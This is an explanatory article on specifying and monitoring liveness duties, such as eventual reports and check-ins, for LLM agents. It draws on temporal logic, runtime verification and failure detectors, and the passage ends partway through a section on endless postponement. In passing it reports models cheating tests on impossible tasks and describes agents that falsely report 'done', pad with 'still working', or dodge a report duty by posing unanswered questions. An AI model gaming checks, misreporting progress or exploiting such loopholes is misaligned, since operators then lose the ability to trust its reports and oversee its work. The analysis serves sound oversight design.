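# Liveness obligations for AI agents: specifying, training and checking that required actions eventually happen

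## What safety and liveness mean for an AI agent

A liveness obligation requires that something eventually happen, such as a program finishing or a server answering each request. A safety requirement forbids something from ever happening. Computer scientists drew this distinction in the 1970s for programs that run several processes at once. It matters for AI agents, meaning large language models (LLMs) that act through software tools with little supervision, because most rules for agents are prohibitions, and an agent can obey every prohibition by doing nothing.

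An agent might be assigned to migrate a customer database to a new server overnight, after its operator has gone home. It must check in regularly, report when it is done or blocked, and never delete data that has no backup. Software can enforce the backup rule by refusing the forbidden command. Checking in and reporting are harder to enforce, because refusing commands will not make a silent agent send a message.

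### The agent loop and its trace

An LLM on its own only produces text. A surrounding program turns it into an agent by running a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes OpenAI's version. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Anthropic documents the same cycle for Claude, using an example session in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. It then reads two files, edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth turn, it writes that the bug is fixed, and the run ends because that response contains no tool call.

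So the run ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the job is done. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents its Copilot command-line agent, describes one signal that fires whenever the loop ends and a separate, optional signal that fires only if the model marks the task complete. An external limit can also end a run. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have stopped the test-fixing session before the edit. A run that hits the cap returns an error code and no final message, so nobody gets a report, even though the agent did not choose to omit it.

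Requirements on an agent's run apply to its trace, the recorded sequence of events in the run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) builds the trace from user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, and leaves out the model's internal reasoning. Each event makes certain propositions true or false. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a fixed set of propositions about whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument or a message matches a pattern, and how many calls the agent has made so far. A program can check all of these without using another model as a judge.

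Five propositions are enough to describe the migration: `task` (the operator assigns the job), `delete_unbacked` (the agent deletes data that has no backup), `check_in`, `done_report` and `blocked_report`. A good overnight run might look like this.

| Position | Event | True propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator assigns the migration | `task` |
| 2 | The agent backs up the customer table | none |
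| 3 | The agent writes "backup complete, copying now" | `check_in` |
| 4 | The agent copies the table to the new server | none |
| 5 | The agent deletes the old table | none, because a backup exists |
| 6 | The agent writes "migration complete, row counts match" | `done_report`, `check_in` |

The meaning of any property that counts steps depends on which events count as steps. Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's actions and record each tool result with the call that produced it, so "next" in their formulas means the agent's next action.

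### Four requirements in temporal logic

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced a compact language for stating requirements on traces. Classical work on correctness had dealt with programs that compute a result and stop. Pnueli also considered operating systems, where halting is abnormal and correctness means responding to every request. The paper introduced two operators, G and F, and modern linear temporal logic (LTL) has two more.

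- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later position.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later position.
- X p ("next"): p holds at the next position.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some position, and p holds at every position before that.

With these the operator's wishes become formulas.

- The backup rule is `G ¬delete_unbacked`. At no position does the agent delete data that has no backup.
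- The report duty is `G(task → F(done_report ∨ blocked_report))`. Whenever the operator assigns the job, a report of one kind or the other eventually follows.
- The check-in duty is `GF(check_in)`. At every position there is still a check-in to come.
- The report deadline is `G(task → F≤k(done_report ∨ blocked_report))`, where `F≤k p` is short for `p ∨ Xp ∨ XXp` and so on, up to k X's. The report arrives within k steps.

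The report duty is a response obligation. It has the shape `G(p → Fq)`, which Pnueli offered as the general form of correct response, where every request eventually gets an answer. The check-in duty is a recurrence obligation. It requires infinitely many check-ins on an infinite run, but a single check-in at the last position is enough on a finite trace, because it comes at or after every other position. The agent in the table could have skipped its message at position 3 and still satisfied the formula. An operator who wants a check-in every hour has to state that interval in the requirement.

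### Safety, liveness and invariants

The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977). In that paper, a safety property "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property states that something must happen. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) traces the pair to Robert Floyd's earlier work on single-process programs. Floyd had proved separately that a program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so both ideas needed a more general form.

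The problem with the idle agent already appears in Lamport's first example. One process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety requirement is that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, where b is the capacity. This is an invariant, meaning a condition on single states that holds in every state the program can reach. Lamport's proof of it holds even for executions in which one process stops forever. To prove the matching liveness property, that the processes keep sending and receiving messages forever, Lamport has to exclude executions that "freeze" a process.

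"Must happen" and "must not happen" are still loose descriptions. The report deadline could go under either, since one can read it as demanding a report or as forbidding a late one. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give definitions that settle such cases. They treat a property as a set of traces, namely those that satisfy it, and ask what a finite prefix, the part of a trace seen so far, can establish. (Their traces are infinite; for a run that stops, they repeat the final state for ever.)

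A property P is a safety property if every violation can no longer be undone after finitely many steps. Formally, every trace σ that is not in P has a finite prefix with no continuation in P.

A property P is a liveness property if every finite prefix α can be extended by some continuation β so that αβ is in P.

Under these definitions, the backup rule is a safety property, because once the agent has deleted the only copy of a table, no later action can remove that deletion from the trace. The report duty is a liveness property, because however long the agent has been silent, it can still satisfy the duty by reporting. The check-in duty is also a liveness property, but it requires an endless series of check-ins, so no single moment completes it. The deadline is a safety property, because once k steps have passed without a report, the violation is permanent.

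Invariants are the simplest safety properties, and whether a safety property is an invariant depends on what counts as part of the state. "No deletion before a backup" concerns the order of two events, so a snapshot of the deletion alone cannot show whether the rule was followed. If the state includes a flag that records whether a backup exists, the same rule becomes an invariant. Lamport notes in his retrospective that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, but they cannot do this for the report duty.

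Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose the operator wants the report to arrive and nothing to be deleted before then. In LTL this is `¬delete U report`, where `delete` is any deletion and `report` is a report of either kind. Alpern and Schneider split "until" into a safety part, here that no deletion comes before a report, and a liveness part, here that a report eventually comes. An agent that deletes nothing and never reports satisfies only the safety part. If it instead wipes the old server at position 3 and reports having done so at position 9, it satisfies only the liveness part.

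Their main theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The published proof uses topology, but one can follow it with prefixes alone. Given any property P, let C be the set of traces whose every prefix has some continuation in P. C is the tightest safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of all traces that are in P or outside C. A trace in both C and L must be in P, so the intersection is exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If the prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside C and therefore in L.

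The theorem means that a complete specification for an agent has at most these two kinds of content, and that a list of prohibitions covers only one of them. The two kinds also need different proofs. To prove an invariant, one shows that it holds at the start and that no step breaks it. To prove that something eventually happens, one typically finds a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of tables still to copy. This second kind of proof also needs assumptions about the agent's surroundings. Pnueli requires a fair scheduler, which never indefinitely delays a process that is ready to run. The migration agent needs something similar from its tools, because a copy command that never returns will hold up even an agent that makes no mistakes.

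### Why prohibitions are not enough

If the operator assigns the migration and the agent does nothing, the resulting trace satisfies the backup rule. It would also satisfy a rule against leaking customer records, a rule against exceeding a budget, and any number of other prohibitions on actions. It does not satisfy every safety property, because the report deadline is formally a safety property and the idle trace violates it. But the deadline is a duty to act with a time limit attached, and anyone who writes it down already has that duty in mind.

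An agent can pass some benchmark tasks by doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents largely by checking whether the database ends up in the correct state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returns immediately without acting passes 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. On those tasks, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, and the scorer doesn't require any particular text in the reply. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) separately tested the official scorer and found that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks. These figures describe the scoring and do not imply that real agents pass by idling. But because the scorer can only check for wrong changes on such tasks, an agent that correctly refuses a request and one that does nothing both pass.

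Guardrails for agents have a related limit, because a typical guardrail inspects each tool call and either allows or blocks it. *Soteria* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. An ordinary guardrail can block a write that lacks a prior read, but it cannot ensure that the later read happens. Xiao and colleagues note the same gap in FORGE, a system for enforcing policies on groups of agents. Its policies can require a past condition but not a follow-up action. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes an architecture that checks every state change against global invariants, and leaves liveness to a follow-up paper.

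An agent that writes "still working" at every step forever is worse for the operator than an idle agent, which is at least easy to notice. It obeys the backup rule because it deletes nothing, and it fulfils the check-in duty if "still working" counts as a check-in. It fails only the report duty, and there is no particular step at which it broke that duty, because at each step the report could still have come next.

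Real activity can hide the same failure. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Operators*, a tutorial on Lamport's specification language, illustrates it with philosophers who share forks around a table and each need two to eat. In the tutorial's algorithm somebody can always make a move, so the system never deadlocks. But it can livelock, because a philosopher can keep putting a fork down and immediately picking it up again while nobody else gets two forks. The migration agent is in livelock if it keeps copying half a table, hitting an error and rolling back until morning.

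Liveness alone is also not enough. An agent that deletes the whole customer database at position 2, with no backup, then writes "done" and keeps checking in for ever has met both the report duty and the check-in duty. By definition, a liveness property rules out no finite prefix, so any harm an agent can do in a finite time is compatible with any single liveness property.

### Why "done or blocked"

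A simpler report duty, `G(task → F done_report)`, would be impossible for any agent to meet truthfully if the new server were down all night or the agent's password had expired.

*Liveness Requirements*, a set of course notes by Alur and Tinelli, works through the same difficulty with two trains that share a bridge and a controller that sets the signals. The first version of the requirement is that the west train gets onto the bridge again and again. No controller can guarantee this, presumably because no signal can make a train arrive. The second version is that a waiting west train eventually gets a green light, which the controller can't guarantee either if the east train never leaves the bridge. The notes repair the second version in two ways. One is to assume that the east train does not stay on the bridge forever. The other is to add an alternative, so that eventually either the west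 train gets its green light or the east train is on the bridge.

Both repairs also work for the migration, where the choice between them matters more than it does for trains. With an assumption, the duty becomes "provided the server comes back, the agent eventually reports that it is done". If the server stays down, the agent owes the operator nothing, just when the operator most needs to hear from it. With an alternative, the duty still applies, and the agent can meet it by saying that it is blocked. The agent still needs a working channel to the operator, but that is a much weaker assumption than a working server.

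An agent that is required to succeed at an impossible task may cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that models could pass the tests only by cheating. Frontier models of the time cheated frequently, and stronger models generally did so more. An operator who accepts only "done" should therefore expect some false reports of "done", and probably more of them on jobs that have gone wrong.

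Existing software differs in how much room it leaves for an agent to report that it is blocked. In Bolin's account of Codex, the message that ends a turn may be a follow-up question to the user, and Anthropic's documentation says that when Claude is refused a tool, it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Both behaviours leave room for a blocked report. GitHub's unattended mode is stricter. If the loop ends before the model has marked the task complete, the program sends the model a message telling it to carry on and not to declare completion while it has open questions or has hit an error. This is a sensible remedy for agents that give up early, but if an agent's server really is down, neither ending the loop nor marking the task complete shows that the agent is blocked.

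An agent could satisfy the formula by sending a blocked report at the first error message, or before trying anything, or by sending a false `done_report`. Two more conditions require the reports to be true: `G(done_report → migrated)` and `G(blocked_report → obstacle)`, where `migrated` means that the data has moved and `obstacle` means that something is blocking the migration. Both are safety properties. A script can check `migrated` by comparing the two databases. Checking `obstacle` is harder, because from the trace alone an agent that could not continue may look much like one that did not try very hard.

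## Proofs about checking: what a monitor can decide

A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and gives a verdict on a requirement after each event. At three in the morning, a monitor on the migration agent has only the events so far, but a definite verdict has to hold whatever the agent does next. The monitor can give a definite verdict that a prohibition has been violated, because a forbidden deletion stays in the trace. Duties to act are harder to judge, because the agent may still act later. An operator who wants a definite verdict on a duty has to add, for example, a deadline, an end to the run or an assumption about the tools.

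### Three verdicts

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines the verdict on a prefix in terms of every infinite trace that could continue it.

- The verdict is "satisfied" if every continuation satisfies the formula.
- It is "violated" if no continuation does.
- It is "inconclusive" if some continuations satisfy the formula and others don't.

A definite verdict never changes, and a correct monitor gives it at the first event that justifies it. The table applies the definition to a short night that goes badly. As before, `report` means either kind of report and also counts as a check-in.

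| Position | Event | `G ¬delete_unbacked` | `F report` | `G(task → F report)` | `GF check_in` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator assigns the migration | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 2 | The agent writes "starting now" | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 3 | The agent deletes a table that has no backup | violated | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
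| 4 | The agent writes "blocked, a table is missing" | violated | satisfied | inconclusive | inconclusive |

The monitor can refute the backup rule but can never confirm it, because a prefix that obeys the rule might continue with a deletion that breaks it. It can permanently confirm "eventually report" once it sees a report, but can never refute that requirement, because the next event could be a report.

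The monitor can neither confirm nor refute the general report duty, `G(task → F report)`. Before position 4, the agent might still report. After position 4, the operator might assign a second task, and the agent might never report on it. The monitor also cannot decide the check-in duty, because any prefix could be followed by infinitely many check-ins or by none.

An operator can make use of the difference between `F report` and the general duty by starting a fresh monitor for each job that watches only for that job's report. The monitor can then confirm that the duty has been met for that job when the report arrives, but it still cannot establish that a report will never come.

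A monitor with only two verdicts would have to lump together cases that an operator wants to keep apart. Take the rule that the agent deletes nothing until it has made a backup. Once the agent has made a backup without deleting anything first, it can no longer break the rule, and the monitor can stop. Before the backup, the agent could still break the rule, even if it has deleted nothing so far. Bauer and colleagues make this argument with a program that must not start new threads before it has finished initialising.

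### Monitorability

After some prefixes, a monitor can never reach a definite verdict, however the trace continues. Bauer and colleagues call such prefixes "ugly" and call a formula monitorable if it has none. `G ¬delete_unbacked` and `F report` are both monitorable. For the general report duty and the check-in duty, even the empty prefix is ugly, so a monitor can never reach a definite verdict on either.

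Duties of this kind are common in practice. The same paper built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a survey of specifications for real systems. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always gave the verdict "inconclusive". The other 54 were monitorable. In the worst case, a monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the number of states in these monitors was in the same range as the formula's length.

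Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict always remains possible, so a particular run may never produce one. For example, `F report` is monitorable, but no monitor can detect that an agent that stays idle for ever violates it. The paper gives a more surprising example, a monitorable formula that is neither a safety property nor one that a finite prefix always confirms when it holds. In terms of the migration, it is `((read_only ∨ sandbox) U report) ∨ G read_only`. The agent must work either in read-only mode or in a sandbox until it reports, unless it stays in read-only mode for ever. The monitor can confirm compliance when the agent reports, or a violation if the agent steps outside both modes before then. But the monitor stays inconclusive for ever both for an agent that never leaves read-only mode, which complies, and for one that never leaves the sandbox, which doesn't.

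For a program with finitely many states and a complete model, a repeated state shows that the program could repeat the loop forever. But a monitor usually reads only a few variables, as Bauer and colleagues point out, so two moments that look the same in the trace may differ in something it can't read. The inference is weaker still for an LLM agent, because each tool result lengthens its prompt and so changes its input. Three identical failed commands in a row are good practical evidence of a livelock, but they don't prove that the fourth attempt will be the same.

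### Following a duty with formula progression

A monitor can keep a formula that describes what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, and rewrite it after every event, so it doesn't have to store the whole trace. This technique is called formula progression. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies it to LLM agents.

The rewriting depends on two equivalences, `Fφ ≡ φ ∨ XFφ` and `Gφ ≡ φ ∧ XGφ`. "Eventually φ" means that φ holds now or "eventually φ" holds from the next position. "Always φ" means that φ holds now and "always φ" holds from the next position. To progress a formula through an event, the monitor replaces each proposition about the present with true or false, removes one X from each subformula about the next position, and simplifies the result.

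Write D for the report duty, `G(task → F report)`, and take the four events from the table again.

1. The operator assigns the job, so `task` is true and `report` is false. By the second equivalence, D requires `task → F report` now and D again from the next position. Since `task` is true, the implication reduces to `F report`. There is no report yet, so `F report` carries over to the next position. The remaining formula is `F report ∧ D`.
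2. The agent writes "starting now", so both propositions are false. `F report` carries over again. D creates no new duty, because an implication with a false trigger is true. The remaining formula is still `F report ∧ D`.
3. The agent deletes the table. As far as this duty is concerned, nothing has changed, and `F report ∧ D` remains.
4. The agent reports that it is blocked. `F report` becomes true and drops out, which leaves D.

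The pending obligation is the extra `F report`, which appears when the task is assigned and disappears when the agent reports. The formula alternates between D and `F report ∧ D` and never reduces to true or false, so the monitor never reaches a verdict, as the monitorability result implies.

Progression also exposes a mistake in the specification. If the operator assigns a second job before the agent has reported on the first, the remaining formula `F report ∧ F report ∧ D` simplifies to `F report ∧ D`, so one report discharges both duties. An operator who wants two reports needs a separate proposition for each job, such as `report_1` and `report_2`.

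The verdict "inconclusive" at position 3 leaves out the fact that a report is due. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore splits the inconclusive verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false". To choose between them, the monitor evaluates the formula as though the trace ended at the current event. This requires two versions of "next". At the last position, where there is no next event, the strong version is false and the weak version is true. "Eventually" uses the strong version, so an unmet `F report` counts as false. "Always" uses the weak version, so a prohibition with no violation so far counts as true.

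Under these rules the report duty is possibly false at positions 1 to 3 and possibly true at position 4. The check-in duty is possibly true exactly when the latest event is a check-in, so on this trace its verdict changes at every position. Even an excellent agent gets "possibly false" for most of the night because it has not finished, so the verdict does not predict failure. The fourth verdict gives the operator a list of open duties.

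### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that stands between the agent and its tools can also intervene. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and terminating the program just before a step that would break the policy. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work roughly like this, and so do guardrails that stop an agent's run.

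Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It has to decide from the prefix alone, without information about what the program will do later. Suppose a prefix is unacceptable as it stands but would become acceptable with one more event, like a job assignment that still lacks its report. The program might stop there, so the monitor has to forbid the prefix, which also rules out every good run that begins that way. The method therefore works only for policies under which a bad prefix stays bad whatever follows. The monitor also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, and the policies that meet both conditions are the safety properties.

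In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. The monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Likewise, once the migration agent has finished copying, a monitor could block every tool call except the report, and the agent could still stop without sending it. Halting the agent before its first action enforces every policy of this kind, so a monitor never violates one by being too strict.

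Stronger monitors can enforce some liveness properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study edit automata, which intercept each action and can suppress it or insert other actions into the output. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program runs as if they had succeeded, then release them once the series becomes acceptable. Databases handle transactions in much the same way. One liveness policy in the paper requires a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. The automaton withholds every action until the program performs the audit. If the audit never comes, none of the program's actions take effect, and the empty run that results satisfies the policy.

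The method works for properties the paper calls renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so a satisfying run keeps returning to points where nothing is outstanding and the monitor can release the actions it is holding. For example, `G(delete → F report)`, which requires the agent to eventually report after any deletion, is a renewal property. The monitor can hold each deletion until the report arrives, so an agent that never reports never deletes anything.

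This trick doesn't work for the original report duty, because the triggering event is the operator's assignment, which has already happened and which the monitor cannot withhold. Even if the monitor suppresses all the agent's work, the assignment remains unanswered. The trick can also fail when duties overlap. Ligatti and colleagues consider a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. If it always opens the next resource before closing the last one, it eventually closes each of them, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release anything. The same could happen with an agent that has a constant stream of jobs, each needing its own report.

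In practice, the monitor also can't withhold an email and report it as sent if the agent needs the reply to continue, and it can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't hold. For the migration, withholding is realistic if the agent works on a staging copy and the monitor makes the changes live only after a report, but not if the agent has to communicate with the live server.

An edit automaton can also insert actions, but using this to supply a missing report has three difficulties. First, the automaton acts only when the program attempts an action, so it cannot respond to an agent that attempts none. Second, without a deadline, the agent might still be about to report, so inserting a report at any point could alter a run that needed no correction. Third, the monitor may have nothing to put in the report except that it has received nothing from the agent.

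Later work removes the first difficulty. Hublet, Lima and colleagues describe proactive enforcers, which can issue commands at any time, not only in response to an action, and implement one called EnfGuard. *In the Nick of Time* describes a mechanism for timed obligations that averts violations using the target system's existing functions and derives the necessary action automatically from the policy. The program that runs an LLM agent is well placed to do this because it controls when the model is queried. GitHub's unattended mode already does something similar when it prompts a model that stopped early to continue. Such a program can get a message from a silent agent at any time, as long as the model responds, but this does not ensure that the message is true.

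### Deadlines

The usual fix is to give the duty a deadline, which turns it into a safety property called bounded response, `G(task → F≤k report)`.

With k = 2, progression past the assignment at position 1 of the bad night leaves the duty `F≤1 report`. Position 2 brings no report and leaves `F≤0 report`, so the next event must be a report. At position 3 the agent deletes a table instead, so the formula becomes false and the monitor's verdict is "violated", one step before the report arrives. The bound drops by one at each step without a report, whereas the unbounded duty stayed the same. For a single job, the monitor is now certain to decide eventually whether the duty was met, provided the steps keep coming.

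That proviso makes the choice of unit important. If a step is an action by the agent, then an agent that stops acting also stops the count. Schneider found a version of this problem in policies that limit how long a program may deny someone a resource. A monitor can enforce a limit in execution steps by halting the program, because a halted program takes no more steps. In the migration example, the monitor would stop the agent just before the deadline, and the operator would still have no report. Halting cannot enforce a limit in seconds, because the clock keeps running after the program stops.

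*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into a general theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The paper compares two policies. One forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking logins. The other requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A request followed by three ticks without a delivery is still compliant, so the monitor must allow it. The fourth tick breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot block it. A monitor can therefore detect a missed wall-clock deadline the moment it passes, but cannot prevent the miss by stopping the agent.

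There is a good case for going further and saying that deadlines are all anyone needs. A report that arrives after a thousand years satisfies `F report` but is useless. Operators only ever observe finite traces, and no finite trace can show that an agent has broken an unbounded duty. If a requirement has no detectable consequences, it is fair to ask why it is in the specification.

The difficulty is in choosing the number. The operator of the migration may not know whether it will take two hours or nine. A deadline of three hours produces a false alarm on every large database, and it gives a careful agent a reason to declare itself blocked when it is merely slow. A deadline of twelve hours is safe, but if the agent dies in the first minute the operator learns of it the next day. The right number also changes whenever somebody changes the server, the model or the size of the job, while "eventually"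 stays correct. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that the recipient of a valid invoice must eventually pay it, which allows payment at once or months later. (Most real invoices do have a due date, so the example cuts both ways.)

As a middle position, designers can require that some bound exist without stating it. *From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2009) adds a "prompt eventually" operator to LTL, which requires a single number k such that every wait in every run ends within k steps. This rules out an agent that answers its first request after one step, its second after two, and so on. That agent meets the ordinary response obligation, because every request gets an answer, but no single bound covers all its waits. The stronger requirement is useful in a proof about a design, but it doesn't help a monitor, because however long the agent has been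 silent, k could be larger.

On balance, the unbounded duty better states what the operator wants from a design, but a deadline works better as an instruction to a monitor. An operator who can't predict whether a migration will take two hours or nine can still set a deadline by requiring a check-in at least every thirty minutes until the final report.

### Settling duties when the run ends

The other common repair is to wait until the trace ends. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) set out finite-trace LTL in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. It evaluates the same operators on a trace that stops, so a pending `F report` is false at the end, and the monitor can record a violation without anyone having chosen a deadline. Tools for LLM agents have adopted this approach. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that waits until the run ends to judge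 any obligation that depends on a later step, and the contracts of Xiao and colleagues keep a pending response open until the session closes.

This works well for the report duty. An agent breaks the duty if it stops calling tools without having reported, and the monitor can detect that immediately.

The finite-trace reading of `GF check_in` works badly for the check-in duty. A finite trace satisfies the formula exactly when its last step is a check-in, because nothing comes after that step. Basin and colleagues use the same reading in an example, where a finite trace satisfies "always eventually a tick" only if it is empty or its last action is a tick. Under this reading, an agent that is silent for nine hours and then writes "hello" passes, while an agent that checks in every ten minutes and ends the night by closing a database connection fails.

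The larger weakness is that a run that never ends never gets a final verdict. An agent that writes "still working" at every step keeps its run open and its duty pending. The agent also has some control over when it is judged, because the run normally ends when the model stops calling tools. If the surrounding program stops every run after 200 turns, every duty gets a verdict by then. But this limit is a deadline, with all the difficulties of choosing one, and it applies to the whole run instead of to the duty in question. The designer also has to decide what counts as the end of a run, because if an operator can resume a session the next morning, the agent may then fulfil a duty that was judged to have failed at midnight.

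### Heartbeats, timeouts and failure detectors

Distributed systems have long limited how long a process may stay silent. A process sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and another process raises an alarm if no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout.

Whether a missing heartbeat proves that an agent has crashed depends on what is known about delays. Suppose there is no limit on how long a message or computation can take, and a monitor declares the agent dead after t minutes without a heartbeat. The agent may have crashed at the start, or it may be healthy but its first heartbeat takes t + 1 minutes to arrive. By minute t the monitor has received nothing in either case, so it must give the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong if the agent is healthy. A monitor that never declares an agent dead avoids this error but misses the crash. No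 value of t solves the problem, because the delay can always be longer.

This makes it hard for processes to cooperate. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if delays have no limit and even one process may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the processes ever agree on a value. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg asked how much information about crashes would make agreement possible. They gave each process a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong and may change. They classified detectors by two kinds of property.

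Completeness concerns crashes that a detector misses. Under strong completeness, every correct process (one that never crashes) eventually suspects every crashed process permanently. Under weak completeness, for each process that crashes, at least one correct process eventually suspects it permanently.

Accuracy concerns false alarms, and it comes in four grades.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
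| Strong accuracy | Nobody suspects a process before it crashes |
| Weak accuracy | There is some correct process that nobody ever suspects |
| Eventual strong accuracy | After some time, no correct process suspects any correct process |
| Eventual weak accuracy | After some time, there is some correct process that no correct process suspects |

Either kind of property is trivial to satisfy without the other, completeness by always suspecting everybody and accuracy by never suspecting anybody. Liveness and safety are related in the same way, since an idle agent is safe just as a permanently silent detector is accurate. Chandra and Toueg's main result is that quite poor detectors are still useful. Weak completeness with eventual weak accuracy is enough for the processes to reach agreement, provided that a majority of them do not crash. A detector can meet these two conditions even if it makes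 any finite number of mistakes about every process.

They also show how to build a better detector from heartbeats if delays eventually have a limit, even an unknown one. The detector starts with a guessed timeout for each process. Whenever a heartbeat arrives from a process it suspects, it stops suspecting that process and lengthens the timeout for it. After finitely many mistakes, the timeout exceeds the true limit. From then on, the detector raises no false alarms, and it still permanently suspects any process that crashes.

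For the migration, suppose the timeout starts at 15 minutes and the agent cannot send anything while a copy command is running. A 40-minute copy sets off a false alarm at minute 15. When the agent next checks in, the monitor withdraws the alarm and doubles the timeout to 30 minutes. A second long copy sets off another false alarm, and the monitor doubles the timeout again, to 60 minutes. If no command ever takes longer than 50 minutes, there will be no more false alarms. The operator never had to know the 50-minute limit, but a crash can now go unnoticed for an hour.

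The theory covers processes that either run correctly or stop, but an agent can fail in other ways. What a heartbeat shows therefore depends on what sends it. If the surrounding program sends it on a timer, it shows only that this program is running. The model may still have been rolling back the same half-copied table since midnight. If the model has to write the check-in itself, a heartbeat shows a little more, but the model can easily write "still working" without making progress. A heartbeat turns the check-in duty into something a monitor can refute, but it gives evidence of progress only if its content does, for example by including the number of tables copied, which a script can check against the new server.

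### Fairness assumptions

A missing report need not be the agent's fault. It may be waiting for a copy command that never returns, or for an operator who has gone to bed without answering its question. A specification can allow for this with a fairness assumption, which states what the environment has to do before the agent's duty applies:

`G(call → F return) → G(task → F report)`

If every tool call eventually returns, then every job eventually gets a report. If some call never returns, the left side is false, so the whole formula is true and the agent has not violated it. A similar assumption, `G(question → F answer)`, is that the person eventually answers every question.

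The choice of fairness assumption matters when tools are unreliable. Suppose the new server keeps going down and coming back. Under weak fairness, a server eventually accepts the agent's request if it stays available from some point on, which this server never does. Under strong fairness, a server eventually accepts the request if it is available again and again, so an agent that keeps retrying will get through. A duty to finish that assumes only weak fairness can therefore be too demanding. If the flaky server never accepts a request, weak fairness still holds, so the agent is at fault for not finishing. If the duty assumes strong fairness instead, the server has violated the assumption and the agent is excused.

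The assumption `G(call → F return)` is a response obligation, like the duty itself, so while a call is outstanding the monitor can't tell whether the tool is broken or slow. The combined formula therefore stays inconclusive until the run ends. If a call is still outstanding then, the assumption has failed and the agent is excused. If every call has returned and there is no report, the agent is at fault. The contracts of Xiao and colleagues keep assumptions and guarantees apart so that a checker can record a failed assumption separately from a violation by the agent.

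An assumption this broad also creates a loophole, because the agent chooses which tools to call and which questions to ask. If one unanswered question cancels the duty to report, an agent can escape that duty by asking a question while the operator is asleep, then waiting for an answer. An agent that asks too many questions would escape it too, even without intending to. Narrower assumptions help close the loophole. The duty to say "blocked" should depend only on the channel that carries the message, and the agent should have to report an unanswered question as an obstacle.

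Deadlines also help here, because they can apply to tools as well as agents. "Every tool call returns within ten minutes" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation. If a copy command is still running after eleven minutes, the tool is late, but if it returned after two minutes and the agent has done nothing since, the agent is late. When the tool is late, the surrounding program has to cancel the call and pass the model an error message. Otherwise the agent keeps waiting for the command to return and cannot write the blocked report it owes.

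## Models of endless postponement

The formula `F report` lets an agent postpone its report at every step. Decision theorists, economists and logicians have each described an agent that postpones for ever even though each postponement looks right to it. They give different reasons: waiting may always improve the outcome, the agent may give too much weight to today's effort, or it may rely on its later selves to act. These models are idealised and don't show how often real agents behave this way.

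Bisin and Hyndman (2019) stress that psychologists reserve the word "procrastination" for needless and counterproductive delay, because waiting can be the best strategy when a task is easier at some times than at others.

### When waiting always improves the outcome

The philosopher John Pollock posed a puzzle in 1983 about when to open a bottle of wine. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but Pollock's EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013).

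Suppose the wine is worth 1 − 1/t if drunk on day t, so it is worth 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. It is always worth more the next day, so there is no best day to drink it. But an owner who waits each day because the next is better never drinks the wine and gets nothing.

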